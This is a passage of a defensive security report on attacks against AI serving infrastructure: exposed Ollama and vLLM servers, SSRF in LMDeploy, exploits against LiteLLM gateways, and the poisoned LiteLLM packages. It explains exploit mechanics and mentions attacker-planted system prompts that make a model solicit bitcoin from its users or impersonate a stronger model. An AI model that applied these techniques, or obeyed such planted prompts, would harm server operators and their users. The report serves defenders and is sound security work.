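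Model servers account for only part of this growth. n8n, which connects programs into automated workflows, had the most exposed addresses, with 113,926. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, came second. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI*, reports more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels. The first version with a control panel came out in January 2026, so these panels are all new, and they account for about half of the increase. Without them, the rise would be about 30%. Exposure of LiteLLM, which is part of the serving stack, grew by 97%.

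Censys also read version numbers, and its clearest result is for n8n. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys could read the version on 89% of n8n servers, and that 76% of those, about 77,000 servers, ran a release with at least one critical flaw. The remaining 11% could all be patched or all be unpatched, so the share of n8n servers running an affected release is between 68% and 79%.

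An old version number does not prove that an attack would work. Xie and colleagues point out that some suppliers fix a flaw without changing the version number, and an attack may need a feature that the operator has turned off. A scanner that reads only a gateway's version number can also miss problems, because a current version of the gateway may run with an old copy of Starlette.

The n8n percentage is not a reliable estimate for Ollama or vLLM. Rapid7 did not know which versions the Ollama servers it found were running, so its scan cannot show how many were still vulnerable to Bleeding Llama. Censys's data on older software suggest that owners of exposed servers are slow to update. Owners of servers running Jenkins, a tool for building software, upgraded 5% to 9% of them a month, and that rate changed little when flaws became public. At that pace, about half would still run an old version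 after 7 to 13 months.

### Keys that anyone can read

Scanners find leaked keys much as they find servers. Developers often keep a program's credentials in a file called `.env`, and a web server that publishes the whole project folder will send this file to anyone who requests it by name. Mažonaitė (2026), in *Millions of Publicly Exposed .env Files Put Internet Services at Risk*, describes Mysterium VPN's search for such files. Rankiteo's *Mysterium VPN* reports that the search found 12 million addresses.

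The 12 million figure counts addresses, not leaked AI keys. Several addresses may serve the same file, and a file may hold test values or keys that no longer work. The only way to measure how many keys work is to try them. A provider can do this safely with its own keys, but an outside researcher would be using a stranger's credential. A request that only lists the available models would confirm that a key works, but it wouldn't show the key's spending limit or permissions.

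Another file, `.git/config`, stores the address from which a project downloads its code. Mysterium VPN notes that developers sometimes put a password or access token in that address. Deleting the file from a website does not help if someone has already copied it.

Public code can also expose keys. Version-control systems keep old versions, so a key that a developer deleted last year may still be in the project's history. Secret-scanning programs search for text that matches the format of a provider's keys, and for long strings that look random. Developers should run one over the full history, notebooks, logs and container images, and have it check every change before publication.

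A developer who finds a leaked key should first revoke it at the provider, because the key still works while the code is being edited. They should then create a replacement with a low spending limit, check for unfamiliar use since the leak, and remove the old key from the files. Blocking requests for hidden files on the web server prevents keys from leaking through `.env` or `.git`.

### Finding your own exposed servers

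Operators can count their own exposed model servers more reliably than an internet-wide scan can, because they know which machines are real and what should run on them. These checks are only for machines they are responsible for.

1. **List every machine and address.** Include rented test servers, IPv6 addresses, web proxies and tunnels, which give a private machine a public address. In the example company, this means the two GPU servers and the gateway, plus anything an employee set up for a trial.

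2. **See which programs are listening.** On Linux, `ss -ltnp` lists the open ports. An entry beginning with `127.0.0.1` accepts connections only from the same machine. `0.0.0.0` means every IPv4 network, and `[::]` means every IPv6 network and often IPv4 as well. For Ollama, look for the setting `OLLAMA_HOST`. Other software can change the address too. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a Windows installation of NVIDIA's NemoClaw that exposes Ollama's API without a login.

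3. **Check containers separately.** `docker ps` shows which container ports Docker publishes on the host. The common option `-p 11434:11434` publishes the port on every network. A block in `ufw`, a popular Linux firewall tool, does not stop this, because Docker routes the traffic around it. Cornelißen recommends `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` and Docker 28.0.0 or later, since older versions can still let machines on the same local network connect. A program inside a container usually has to listen on `0.0.0.0`, so Docker's own port setting is the one to check.

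4. **Test from outside.** Use a different network, such as a phone's connection with the VPN off, and ask for the list of models:

```
curl -m 5 http://<public-address>:11434/api/tags
curl -m 5 http://<public-address>:8000/v1/models
```

The first command tests Ollama and the second tests vLLM. If Ollama returns a list, even an empty one, strangers can use it. The example company's vLLM port should not respond, because only the gateway needs access to it. If vLLM rejects the request, the port is still reachable, and some of vLLM's other endpoints need no key. A timeout rules out exposure only for that address and port, so the others on the list need the same test.

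5. **Compare the models with your own records.** `ollama list` shows what is installed. Look for names that contain internet addresses, unfamiliar websites or words such as "beacon" and "probe". Do not run these models or visit the addresses. A clean list proves little, because an intruder can delete entries.

6. **Close what nobody needs.** Return the service to `127.0.0.1`, or put it behind a VPN or a proxy that checks logins. The nginx example in Ollama's documentation only forwards requests, so the operator has to add the login. Kaspersky recommends protecting servers that accept remote requests even if they operate only within a company's network. Operators can also restrict outgoing connections to the model sources they use, and turn off Ollama's cloud models with `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1`.

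If nobody can explain a model on the list, Rapid7 advises treating the server as compromised. The operator should disconnect it, save the logs and if possible the disk, and use a clean machine to replace every credential the server could read. The operator should also rebuild the server, rather than just delete the unexplained model, and check the old configuration before copying it across.

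## Decoy servers: what attackers do and how soon

Rapid7 found traces of strangers on thousands of Ollama servers but could not see what they had done there. Honeypots, which are decoy servers, can record what intruders do. A decoy has no legitimate users, so everyone who contacts it is scanning, doing research or attacking. Some decoys return only fixed replies, others imitate a working service, and a few run the real vulnerable software on an isolated machine.

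### What decoys record and what they miss

For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys that imitated Ollama with no model behind them, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. In 84 days the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the requests only asked which models or which version of Ollama the server had. Most prompts were tests, such as simple sums. A small share of the requests were openly hostile. Visitors tried to read password files, make the server fetch internal addresses, and put commands for mining cryptocurrency into a model's settings. Some tried to install a system prompt that would make the model ask its users for bitcoin.

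Such totals are a poor measure of the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total, while the typical visitor sent two or three. Location also affects the totals. The two cloud decoys received more than three times as many requests as the two at the university. Lenhard counted 426,832 requests to Vectoral's decoys in four weeks. About three quarters were for model lists, version numbers and similar information. Only 6% of the addresses ever sent a request to generate anything, compared with more than a third in the university study.

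Decoy servers cannot measure how often attackers break into real, defended systems. That would require knowing how many real servers were attacked and how many of those were breached, and a decoy provides neither number. A patched server may receive the same hostile requests and reject them all. Decoys also record the early steps of an attack better than the later ones, because an intruder who gets an implausible answer leaves.

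Investigations of real break-ins fill part of this gap. Microsoft examined the LiteLLM break-in described earlier, as well as intrusions at RAGFlow, a document-search system, and Kestra, a workflow program. In all three, the intruders wanted credentials, lasting access and computing power, much like the visitors to decoys. In June 2026, the security firm Darktrace noticed that a company's LiteLLM gateway, which had access to Amazon's hosted models, was mining cryptocurrency (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Security Buzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack* reports that someone also tried to use the company's cloud credentials around that time, but Darktrace could not confirm a connection. These cases confirm that the attacks happen outside decoys, but they don't show how often.

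### Ten requests to an LMDeploy decoy

The best-documented attack on a decoy targeted the inference engine LMDeploy. Before version 0.12.3, LMDeploy downloaded images from any address linked in a chat request, including internal addresses. The attack used these image links for server-side request forgery.

The most valuable internal address is 169.254.169.254, which belongs to the cloud's metadata service. Programs on a rented machine can request temporary credentials from this service, for instance to fetch model files from the company's storage, so nobody has to save a permanent key on the machine. The service answers only requests from the machine itself, so an outsider needs request forgery to use it.

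Sysdig, which sells monitoring software, set up a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy shortly after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page (Sysdig, *CVE-2026-33626*, 2026).

| Time in April 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18th, 15:09 | An advisory appears in LMDeploy's own repository |
| 20th, 21:16 | NVD creates a record for the flaw |
| 21st, 15:04 | GitHub puts the advisory on its main page |
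| 22nd, 03:35 | A visitor makes the decoy ask for cloud credentials |
| 22nd, 03:37 | The visitor tries the port of Redis, a database that often runs beside an engine |
| 22nd, 03:41 | The visitor makes the decoy contact an outside service that logs every contact, then reads the home page and the list of functions and tries a second model |
| 22nd, 03:42 | The visitor calls a function that disconnects one engine from another |
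| 22nd, 03:43 | The visitor tries three more internal ports |

The visitor sent ten requests in about eight and a half minutes. The first arrived 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory reached GitHub's main page, but about three and a half days after the advisory appeared in the project's repository. Sysdig counts from the later time because there is no simple way to search the advisories in individual repositories. An attacker who follows a particular project would have seen the advisory earlier, and the decoy could not have recorded an attack made before it was set up.

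Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time. However, the advisory reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2607* (2026) contains a sample request with the same model name and metadata address as the visitor's first request, so the visitor may have copied it. Sysdig also argues that language models now help attackers turn advisories into exploits. That is plausible in general, but this attack did not require a language model.

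It is less clear what a real victim would have lost. The researcher's demonstration in the advisory proves that LMDeploy contacts an internal address, but it does not show real credentials coing back to the caller. Getting them back is harder because LMDeploy expects an image and the metadata service returns text. Even without the text, an attacker can use differences between error messages to learn which internal ports are open. Sysdig recommends replacing any cloud credentials that a publicly reachable, unpatched LMDeploy server could use.

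### Keeping a server away from internal addresses

To fix this, the server has to look up the name in a web address and check the numerical address that comes back. Rejecting web addresses that contain `127.0.0.1` or `169.254.169.254` fails because the text of an address does not determine where the connection goes. Anyone who owns a domain name can point it to 127.0.0.1, and many programs also accept 2130706433, the same address written as one number.

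The download function also has to connect to the same address that was checked. The fix suggested in the advisory looks up the hostname and approves or rejects the address it gets. If the download function then looks up the hostname again, an attacker who controls the domain can return a public address the first time and an internal one the second.

LMDeploy's developers added a check of the resolved address, but it covered only the first address in a chain of redirects. A redirect is a web server's response telling the client to fetch a different address, and LMDeploy followed redirects automatically. According to OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764*, an attacker could give LMDeploy a harmless-looking public address that redirected to the metadata service. VulnCheck's *lmdeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass of Private-IP Guard* gives this second flaw a severity score of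 9.2, compared with 7.5 for the original.

A researcher reported the redirect flaw on June 12, 2026, got no answer, and published it 36 days later. Within two days, the developers fixed the public code by making it check every redirect, but they had not yet released a fixed version when OX Security wrote about the flaw. Version 0.14.0 is vulnerable, so Sysdig's advice to install 0.12.3 or later is out of date. Version 0.16.0, which operators need anyway for the pickle flaw described earlier, should contain both fixes.

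Operators can also protect the metadata service itself by requiring IMDSv2, Amazon's newer version. The older version answers any ordinary web request from the machine. With IMDSv2, a program must first send a PUT request to get a session token, then include that token in a header of every later request. LMDeploy's picture loader sends only GET requests, and callers cannot add headers to them, so attackers cannot use it to obtain or send a token.

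The operator has to make sessions compulsory (`httpTokens=required`), or the old method still works. Sysdig calls this the most cost-effective control for flaws of this kind. It also recommends a hop limit of one, which stops the session token from reaching containers on Docker's default network. An engine in such a container then needs another source of credentials. IMDSv2 does not protect Redis or other internal services, and an intruder who can run commands on the server can also send the PUT request.

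Limiting outbound traffic covers more of these cases. Most inference servers need to reach only a few destinations, such as their model storage and a logging service. If a firewall allows only those destinations by name, a forged request to any other machine fails, whatever mistake the engine makes. Connections within the same machine, such as those to a local Redis database, usually bypass the firewall, so the database needs its own password. On AWS, security-group rules also do not filter traffic to the metadata service, which is another reason to require sessions.

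A service that accepts pictures from any website cannot list its destinations in advance. It can require callers to include the picture in the request, or it can download pictures on a separate machine with no credentials and no route to the internal network. The example company's text-only engine never needs to download pictures, but its gateway may, so the gateway needs the same restrictions.

### Attacks on LiteLLM gateways

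Over 90 days, Wiz recorded attackers using two flaws in LiteLLM's support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI programs call outside tools such as databases. One is CVE-2026-59822, the login flaw mentioned earlier that let invalid credentials through. Attackers used single-character credentials to request lists of models. The flaw affects versions before 1.84.0, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

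The other flaw, CVE-2026-42271, let callers run commands on the gateway. LiteLLM has a function for testing a tool server before saving its settings, which can include the command that starts the server. LiteLLM ran whatever command it received. Attackers supplied one that downloaded a mining program, started it and deleted the downloaded files. The command then sent back the reply a genuine tool server would give, so the test appeared to succeed. Exploiting this flaw requires a login, unless attackers combine it with BadHost. eSecurity Planet lists the affected versions as 1.74.2 up to the fix in 1.83.7.

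Wiz also reports that intruders read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory. However, the command Wiz publishes starts a new Python process, which would not normally contain the running gateway's key. The command shows that the attackers knew where LiteLLM keeps the key, but it is weaker evidence that they obtained it. On other decoys, they did not need to read the key from memory because it was `sk-1234`, the example in LiteLLM's documentation.

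Default keys also explain much of what Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, found on its own decoys. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* concerns CVE-2026-40217. LiteLLM lets an administrator write a guardrail, a Python function that inspects requests and can block them, and test it on the gateway. To keep this code harmless, LiteLLM checked it against a list of forbidden words, but attackers evaded the list by assembling the words from pieces while the code ran.

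The flaw became public on April 10, 2026, and version 1.83.10 fixed it on April 15. Zenity's decoys received their first requests the day of the fix. Of the 569 requests recorded by late May, 520 arrived that day and contained the same harmless function, which would only show whether the key was valid and the gateway ran the code. Attempts to steal credentials or run system commands came in May. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes "active exploitation" within five days of disclosure, which overstates what the first requests did. All of the attacks depended on guessing the master key, so a gateway with a long random key was safe from them.

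In a larger campaign, attackers tried to make LiteLLM send them its secrets. According to Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel*, 21 addresses sent 2,721 such requests between April and June 2026. Nearly all were requests to test a connection to the attacker's server, with the name of an environment variable in place of the key. A vulnerable gateway replaced the name with the variable's value and sent that value to the attacker. LiteLLM's developers had blocked callers from choosing the destination in 2024, but they checked only the outermost level of the request, and these attackers put the destination one level deeper.

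Zenity reproduced the attack in a laboratory and found that it works if the gateway has no master key or still has the default one. In the recorded requests, the attackers asked for the master key, so success would mostly have told them something they already knew. They may have been compiling a list of badly configured gateways. Attackers could also use the same request to steal the company's OpenAI key by naming the variable that holds it, which would be a serious loss. LiteLLM 1.84.0 and later versions close all the routes that Wiz and Zenity describe.

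Another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42208, let attackers send commands to the gateway's database. SC Media reports attacks within 36 hours of the flaw's disclosure. The delays in these cases are measured from different starting points.

| Case | Clock starts | Delay | What arrived first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | Advisory on GitHub's main page | 12 hours 31 minutes | An attempt to get cloud credentials |
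| The same | Advisory in the project's repository | About 3.5 days | The same |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | Disclosure | Up to 36 hours | An attack on the database |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-40217 | Disclosure | 5 days | Harmless test code |
| The same | Release of the fix | Same day | The same |
| Lenhard's decoys | Decoys go online | Up to 5 hours | A malicious request, not tied to a new flaw |

### Looking for models to use

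GreyNoise, which sells data about internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88%, in eleven days. Requests from these addresses named more than 73 models and used both OpenAI's and Google's formats, probably to find gateways that would pass requests to commercial models without a valid key. The prompts were short and harmless, such as "hi" or a question about how many states the US has. GreyNoise attributes this campaign to a professional attacker because attempts to exploit more than 200 known flaws elsewhere had come from the same addresses.

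GreyNoise's other main finding was a request forgery campaign from 62 addresses in 27 countries. It thinks security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably responsible, because the requests only checked whether a server would contact an outside address. A large total of "attack sessions" can therefore include much research, as well as repeated scans by one operator.

Attackers scan for models because access is worth money. Security companies call the theft of model access "LLMjacking", whether the thief uses a stolen provider key or an open server. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on investigations by its incident-response company Mandiant, reports fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands and underground markets for stolen credentials. Lenhard describes a "relay market" that resells access to American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and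 accounts registered in bulk.

Other thieves want to use the model themselves. Zenity found a group that had run out of paid credits and was using a decoy as a backup for its own system of AI agents. Another visitor used a decoy to run Strix, an autonomous security-testing program, against a French online shop. Its instructions were to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. If the decoy had been a real company's server, that company might have had to explain the attack.

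Strangers also try to use Ollama's cloud models through open servers. Elzer and colleagues recorded more than 9,600 prompts addressed to these models. They also collected 172 system prompts that told a model to pretend to be a more capable one. A reseller might do this to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one, but the study does not establish the purpose.

LiteLLM's budgets do not limit the use of a stolen provider key, because the thief sends requests straight to the provider. The example company should therefore set a spending limit in its OpenAI and Anthropic accounts as well as in the gateway. It should also compare the provider's usage figures with the gateway's log each day. If OpenAI bills for 50 million tokens and the gateway forwarded only 5 million, somebody else is probably using the key.

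### Signs to monitor

Runtime monitoring tracks what programs do while they run, such as which connections they open and which other programs they start. It can detect an intruder who used an unknown flaw, because intruders often take similar steps after getting in, whichever flaw they used.

| Sign | What it may mean | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The engine contacts the metadata service | Request forgery or theft of cloud credentials | The engine uses cloud credentials to fetch its model |
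| The engine contacts an unfamiliar internal address | Someone is mapping the network | Another server in the same installation |
| The engine or gateway starts a shell or a download program | An intruder is running commands | A start-up or maintenance script |
| A server looks up the address of a contact-logging service | An attacker is confirming that a flaw works | The company's own security test |
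| One address tries many models or many keys | A search for usable models | A badly configured client |
| An outside address calls a test or administrative function | An attack on the gateway | An administrator working from home |
| Spending rises, or a key uses a model it never used before | Theft of model access | A new project |
| The processors are busy when there are few requests | Mining | Maintenance or another scheduled job |

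Sysdig says that an inference engine should never connect to private addresses in normal operation. The example company would have to list an exception for the connection between its two servers, which exchange data constantly. File names are a poor guide to whether a program is malicious, since one attacker Wiz observed hid a mining program in a folder named after Anthropic's coding tool. Blocking known addresses also has limited value, because each address in the largest campaign Zenity recorded appeared on only one day.

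An alert may come too late to prevent theft. In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Microsoft researchers Sharma and Sedai (2026) reconstructed an intrusion in which credentials left an inference system 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived. Nobody reads an alert and responds that quickly. A rule that blocks unexpected outbound connections works without human intervention, and the operator can then use the alert to start looking for the cause.

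### How quickly to patch

Most of these findings come from companies that sell the remedies, and they are more likely to write about a flaw that attackers used within hours than about one that nobody touched for months. But the university decoys also recorded constant scanning and a smaller number of real attacks, so the broad picture does not depend on these companies. Zenity also publishes requests that other researchers can replay, and GreyNoise said one campaign was probably the work of researchers, which weakened its own headline.

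The figure of 12 hours and 31 minutes describes one visitor to one decoy. If such attacks arrive at random at a constant average rate, a single arrival after 12.5 hours is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an average wait of anything from about 3.4 hours to about three weeks. The figure shows that an attack can come within a day, but operators can't use it to calculate their own risk.

That possibility is enough to justify patching or disconnecting a publicly reachable server the same day. Patching is a small disruption compared with the loss of every key on a gateway. The decoys were all open to the internet, so they provide no direct evidence about servers that are not exposed. To reach one of those, an attacker would first have to get into the private network, and few of the visitors in these studies showed any sign of trying that against a particular company.

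A server with a closed port is still exposed if outsiders' input can reach the faulty code by another route. For example, if LMDeploy runs on a private network behind a public gateway, a customer can send the gateway an image URL, and the gateway will pass it on to LMDeploy.

| Who can reach the flaw | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet | Patch or disconnect the same day, then check the logs |
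| Any customer, through a gateway | Turn off the feature the same day and patch within a few days; treat open sign-up like the first case |
| Only employees with keys | Patch within a week or two, sooner if the flaw exposes credentials |
| Only machines on a private network | Confirm the isolation from outside, then patch in the next regular update |

These periods are judgments, and a report of attacks on real companies would shorten them. But a hurried upgrade can interrupt the service, and a brand-new release may itself be malicious, as the poisoned LiteLLM packages were. Operators can often gain time with a smaller change. For the LMDeploy flaw, Sysdig suggests using a proxy to remove image URLs from requests or turning off the models that read images, neither of which requires installing new software.

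## The LiteLLM compromise and defences against malicious packages

An operator who installs every new release within minutes may install malware. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two credential-stealing versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python programmers download packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives timings and download counts from the site's own records. Such data are rarely available for attacks on the serving stack.

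### How the attackers got LiteLLM's publishing credential

The attack began with Trivy, a scanner that developers run to find security problems in their software. On March 19, a group called TeamPCP used one of the Trivy project's automated accounts to release a malicious version. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also moved 75 of the 76 version tags of the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system to malicious code. A tag labels one version of the code, but anyone who controls the project can move it to another. Developers who had chosen a tag months earlier could therefore receive the malicious code without changing anything.

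LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy on their build system, which automatically tests and packages their code. The poisoned scanner exposed the credential for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. The attackers used it to upload version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so anyone who checked only the source would have found nothing wrong, as *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) points out.

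The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, `.env` files, command histories, cryptocurrency wallets and the SSH keys used to log in to servers. It also tried to get temporary credentials from the cloud's metadata service. It sent everything to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. According to the official advisory, which Schaumann (2026) reproduces in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, the malware also installed a background service named "System Telemetry Service", which contacted another server for instructions. Uninstalling LiteLLM would not have removed this service.

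### Why version 1.82.8 was worse

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in one of the gateway's source files and ran only when a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 also contained the file `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads `.pth` files every time it starts. They are meant to list extra folders to search for packages, but Python also executes any line that begins with `import`. The malware therefore ran whenever any Python program started in that installation, even one that never used LiteLLM. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, concludes that installing the package was enough to trigger it.

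The `.pth` file also led to the attack's discovery. It started a second Python process to steal data, but each new process read the same file at startup and launched another, until the machine ran out of memory. This happened to Callum McMahon of the research company FutureSearch while he was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor. According to FutureSearch (2026), he had not chosen to install LiteLLM, but the plugin depended on it, so the installer fetched the newest version. McMahon traced the crash to the `.pth` file and published his findings.

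### What the download figures show

PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. It quarantined LiteLLM 1 hour and 12 minutes later, preventing people from installing the package while staff investigated. PyPI gives the total exposure as 2 hours and 32 minutes, which is one minute more than the sum of these intervals, presumably because of rounding. In that time, people and programs downloaded the poisoned versions more than 119,000 times.

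PyPI used this figure to estimate how many installations take whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week. The midpoint, 17.5 million, divided by the 10,080 minutes in a week is about 1,700 a minute, so:

- expected installs of any version: 1,700 × 152 = 258,400
- share that took a poisoned version: 119,000 / 258,400 = 46%

The share is 53% at 15 million installs a week and 39% at 20 million. PyPI gives a range of about 40% to 50%.

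The estimate assumes that installs arrived at the average weekly rate, although the attack happened on a Tuesday, during European working hours. Trend Micro (2026) counted 3.4 million downloads on the previous day alone, which would lower the share to 33%. The estimate also treats every download as an installation, although some downloads came from mirrors and from researchers collecting samples. A build machine that reinstalls its packages a hundred times a day counts a hundred times, so 46% of installs does not mean 46% of users. Even a third would still be a lot of systems running new code within minutes of its release.

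LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with the download count. At 1,700 installs a minute, people would have installed LiteLLM only 68,000 times in 40 minutes, counting every version. Even Trend Micro's higher rate gives only about 95,000. PyPI's longer time is more plausible.

How much the attackers stole is less clear. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the security company Hudson Rock found an archive of 433,909 files, including 118,829 sets of data from build machines, which it linked to 2,488 business domains. Another company, CloudSEK, estimates that the attack may have exposed 434,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK may have counted files as pipelines, since its estimate nearly matches the number of files in the archive.

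### The October attack

LiteLLM's developers moved to a new release system after March. On October 21, attackers used that system to publish version 1.107.0, which contained another credential stealer. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May 27, when a configuration file went into one of the company's public repositories by mistake. The file contained the master key to a server where the company ran AI agents. The developers quickly removed the file and noted which keys they had to revoke, but never revoked the master key.

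On October 10, 136 days later, an attacker used that key to enter the server and found a GitHub access token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The token gave the attacker control of every repository, and GitHub did not require a second login factor. The attacker then ran build jobs that sent out more secrets, including two engineers' access tokens, and pointed the release system at a repository of malicious code.

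A release normally needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to release fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started a release with one stolen access token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

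The package stayed on PyPI for about 1 hour and 43 minutes, and the poisoned container images stayed up for almost an hour longer. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that tags such as `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to these images. In March, by contrast, LiteLLM's official image had been safe because its developers had pinned its dependencies to specific versions. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the October malware again ran every time Python started.

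Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads, or roughly 480 a minute. The rate in March was 780 a minute, but different organisations made the two counts, so the drop does not prove that users had become more careful. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the credentials gave access to. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26.

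### Lock files and internal mirrors

A lock file lists the exact version of every dependency and a checksum, which is a hash of the package file. The installer computes the hash of each file it downloads and stops if it doesn't match. An entry for pip, Python's standard installer, looks like this:

```
litellm==1.82.6 --hash=sha256:<64 hexadecimal digits>
```

With `--require-hashes`, pip won't install any package without a checksum. A system that used this file on March 24 would not have installed a compromised version. At worst, the installation would have failed while LiteLLM was in quarantine.

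Developers often use `pip freeze` for the same purpose, but it records only names and versions. That would have been enough in March, because the attackers published under new version numbers. It would not detect an altered file that kept the old version number, which a company might receive from a mirror that an intruder controls.

Lock files have two weak points. First, a developer who updated a lock file at 11:00 that morning would have recorded a correct checksum of the malware. Second, a lock file protects only the project that uses it. McMahon's copy of LiteLLM arrived through an editor plugin, which a company's lock file for its server software would not cover.

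Build tools and containers need the same treatment. PyPI advises developers to refer to build steps by commit hash instead of by tag, since nobody can attach different code to an existing hash. A container image has a similar identifier, its digest. In October, an operator who had specified a known digest would have kept the old image, while one using `latest` could have received the malware at the next restart.

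An internal mirror is a company's own package server, from which all its machines install. It would have stopped both attacks if it offered only versions that someone had approved. A mirror that fetches whatever a developer requests would have passed the malware on, and might have kept serving its stored copy after PyPI removed the original. Operators of such a mirror should therefore clear its storage after an attack. An approved list takes work to maintain, but a small company with one gateway and one engine can probably manage it.

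### The argument over cooldowns

A dependency cooldown makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age. PyPI gives an example for uv, another Python installer:

```
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

"P3D" means three days. The equivalent setting in pip is `uploaded-prior-to`. Even a one-day cooldown would have blocked both attacks on LiteLLM and a poisoned package from the communications company Telnyx. Attackers published the Telnyx package after the Trivy compromise, and it stayed on PyPI for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

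One objection to cooldowns is that somebody has to install a release before anyone notices that it is malicious. McMahon found the March malware because it crashed his computer. If he had used a cooldown, he would have missed it, and if everyone had, the malware might have stayed unnoticed until the third day and then reached everyone at once. Trend Micro openly advises companies to "let someone else's infrastructure test the newest release" first, which is good advice for one company but can't work if they all follow it.

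If discovery always takes the same number of installs, this objection becomes serious only when almost everyone uses a cooldown. In March, downloads of the poisoned versions averaged about 780 a minute and had reached roughly 62,000 by the first report. If 90% of those installers had used a cooldown, downloads would have come in a tenth as fast and the first report would have taken about 13 hours, well within three days. If 99% had used one, the report would have taken five and a half days, and a three-day cooldown would have been too short.

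Scanners can also examine a package without installing it on a working machine, so discovery doesn't depend entirely on victims. According to Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026), tools the company sells blocked the March versions within seconds. The first report still took 79 minutes to reach PyPI. An alarm in one company's product evidently doesn't protect everyone else, but a cooldown gives such alarms time to reach PyPI. PyPI also lets trusted reporters trigger a quarantine automatically, as they did for Telnyx, although that quarantine came nearly two hours after the first report.

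Cooldowns are worth using because they take almost no effort and would have stopped the past attacks on LiteLLM. They do little against malware that scanners miss and that does nothing visible for weeks, and attackers who know that many users wait three days before installing a release have a reason to write such malware.

Security fixes need an exception to the cooldown. An attack can come within a day of an advisory, as it did with LMDeploy, so a server open to the internet can't wait three days for a patch. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates to developers, skip the cooldown for security updates by default. The exception should apply only when a published advisory names the fixed version. If a release's own description were enough, an attacker could avoid the cooldown by calling the malware an urgent fix.

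LiteLLM's developers have since started sending fixes for the most severe flaws to a private registry first. They explain that a public patch can show attackers how a flaw works. Customers who use the registry get more time to patch before attackers learn of the flaw. However, fewer outsiders can examine a private release, so those customers rely more heavily on LiteLLM's own checks.

### Publishing credentials and build records

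Anyone holding the permanent credential stolen in March could publish from any computer. Under PyPI's alternative, trusted publishing, the project's owner registers a repository and a build procedure with PyPI. When that procedure runs, GitHub or another supported platform signs a statement identifying it, and PyPI issues a short-lived access token. The build system therefore holds no permanent publishing credential that a compromised scanner could steal.

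Trusted publishing would probably have prevented the March attack if the developers had also deleted the old credential. Malicious code that runs inside the publishing step can still request a new access token, so the scanner has to run in a separate step. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* (2026) describes plans for isolated build steps and short-lived publishing credentials, and PyPI reports that LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after March.

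*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from the maker of a rival gateway, says that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely". That is true of a stolen PyPI credential, but the October attacker did not need one, because control of the GitHub repositories was enough to make the official system publish the malware. Trusted publishing moves the trust from a credential to the build system, which then needs at least as much protection. The approval device in LiteLLM's office was therefore a good idea, because a remote attacker can't press its button, but it works only if no online account can switch off the approval requirement.

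An attestation is a signed record of which repository and build procedure produced a package. If LiteLLM had routinely published attestations before March, an installer that required them would have rejected the poisoned versions for lacking a valid one. PyPI recently made attestations easier to find by adding a security tab and warnings about a package's origin (Pogorelec, 2026, *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*). People who install packages automatically never see that tab, so the check has to be part of the installation.

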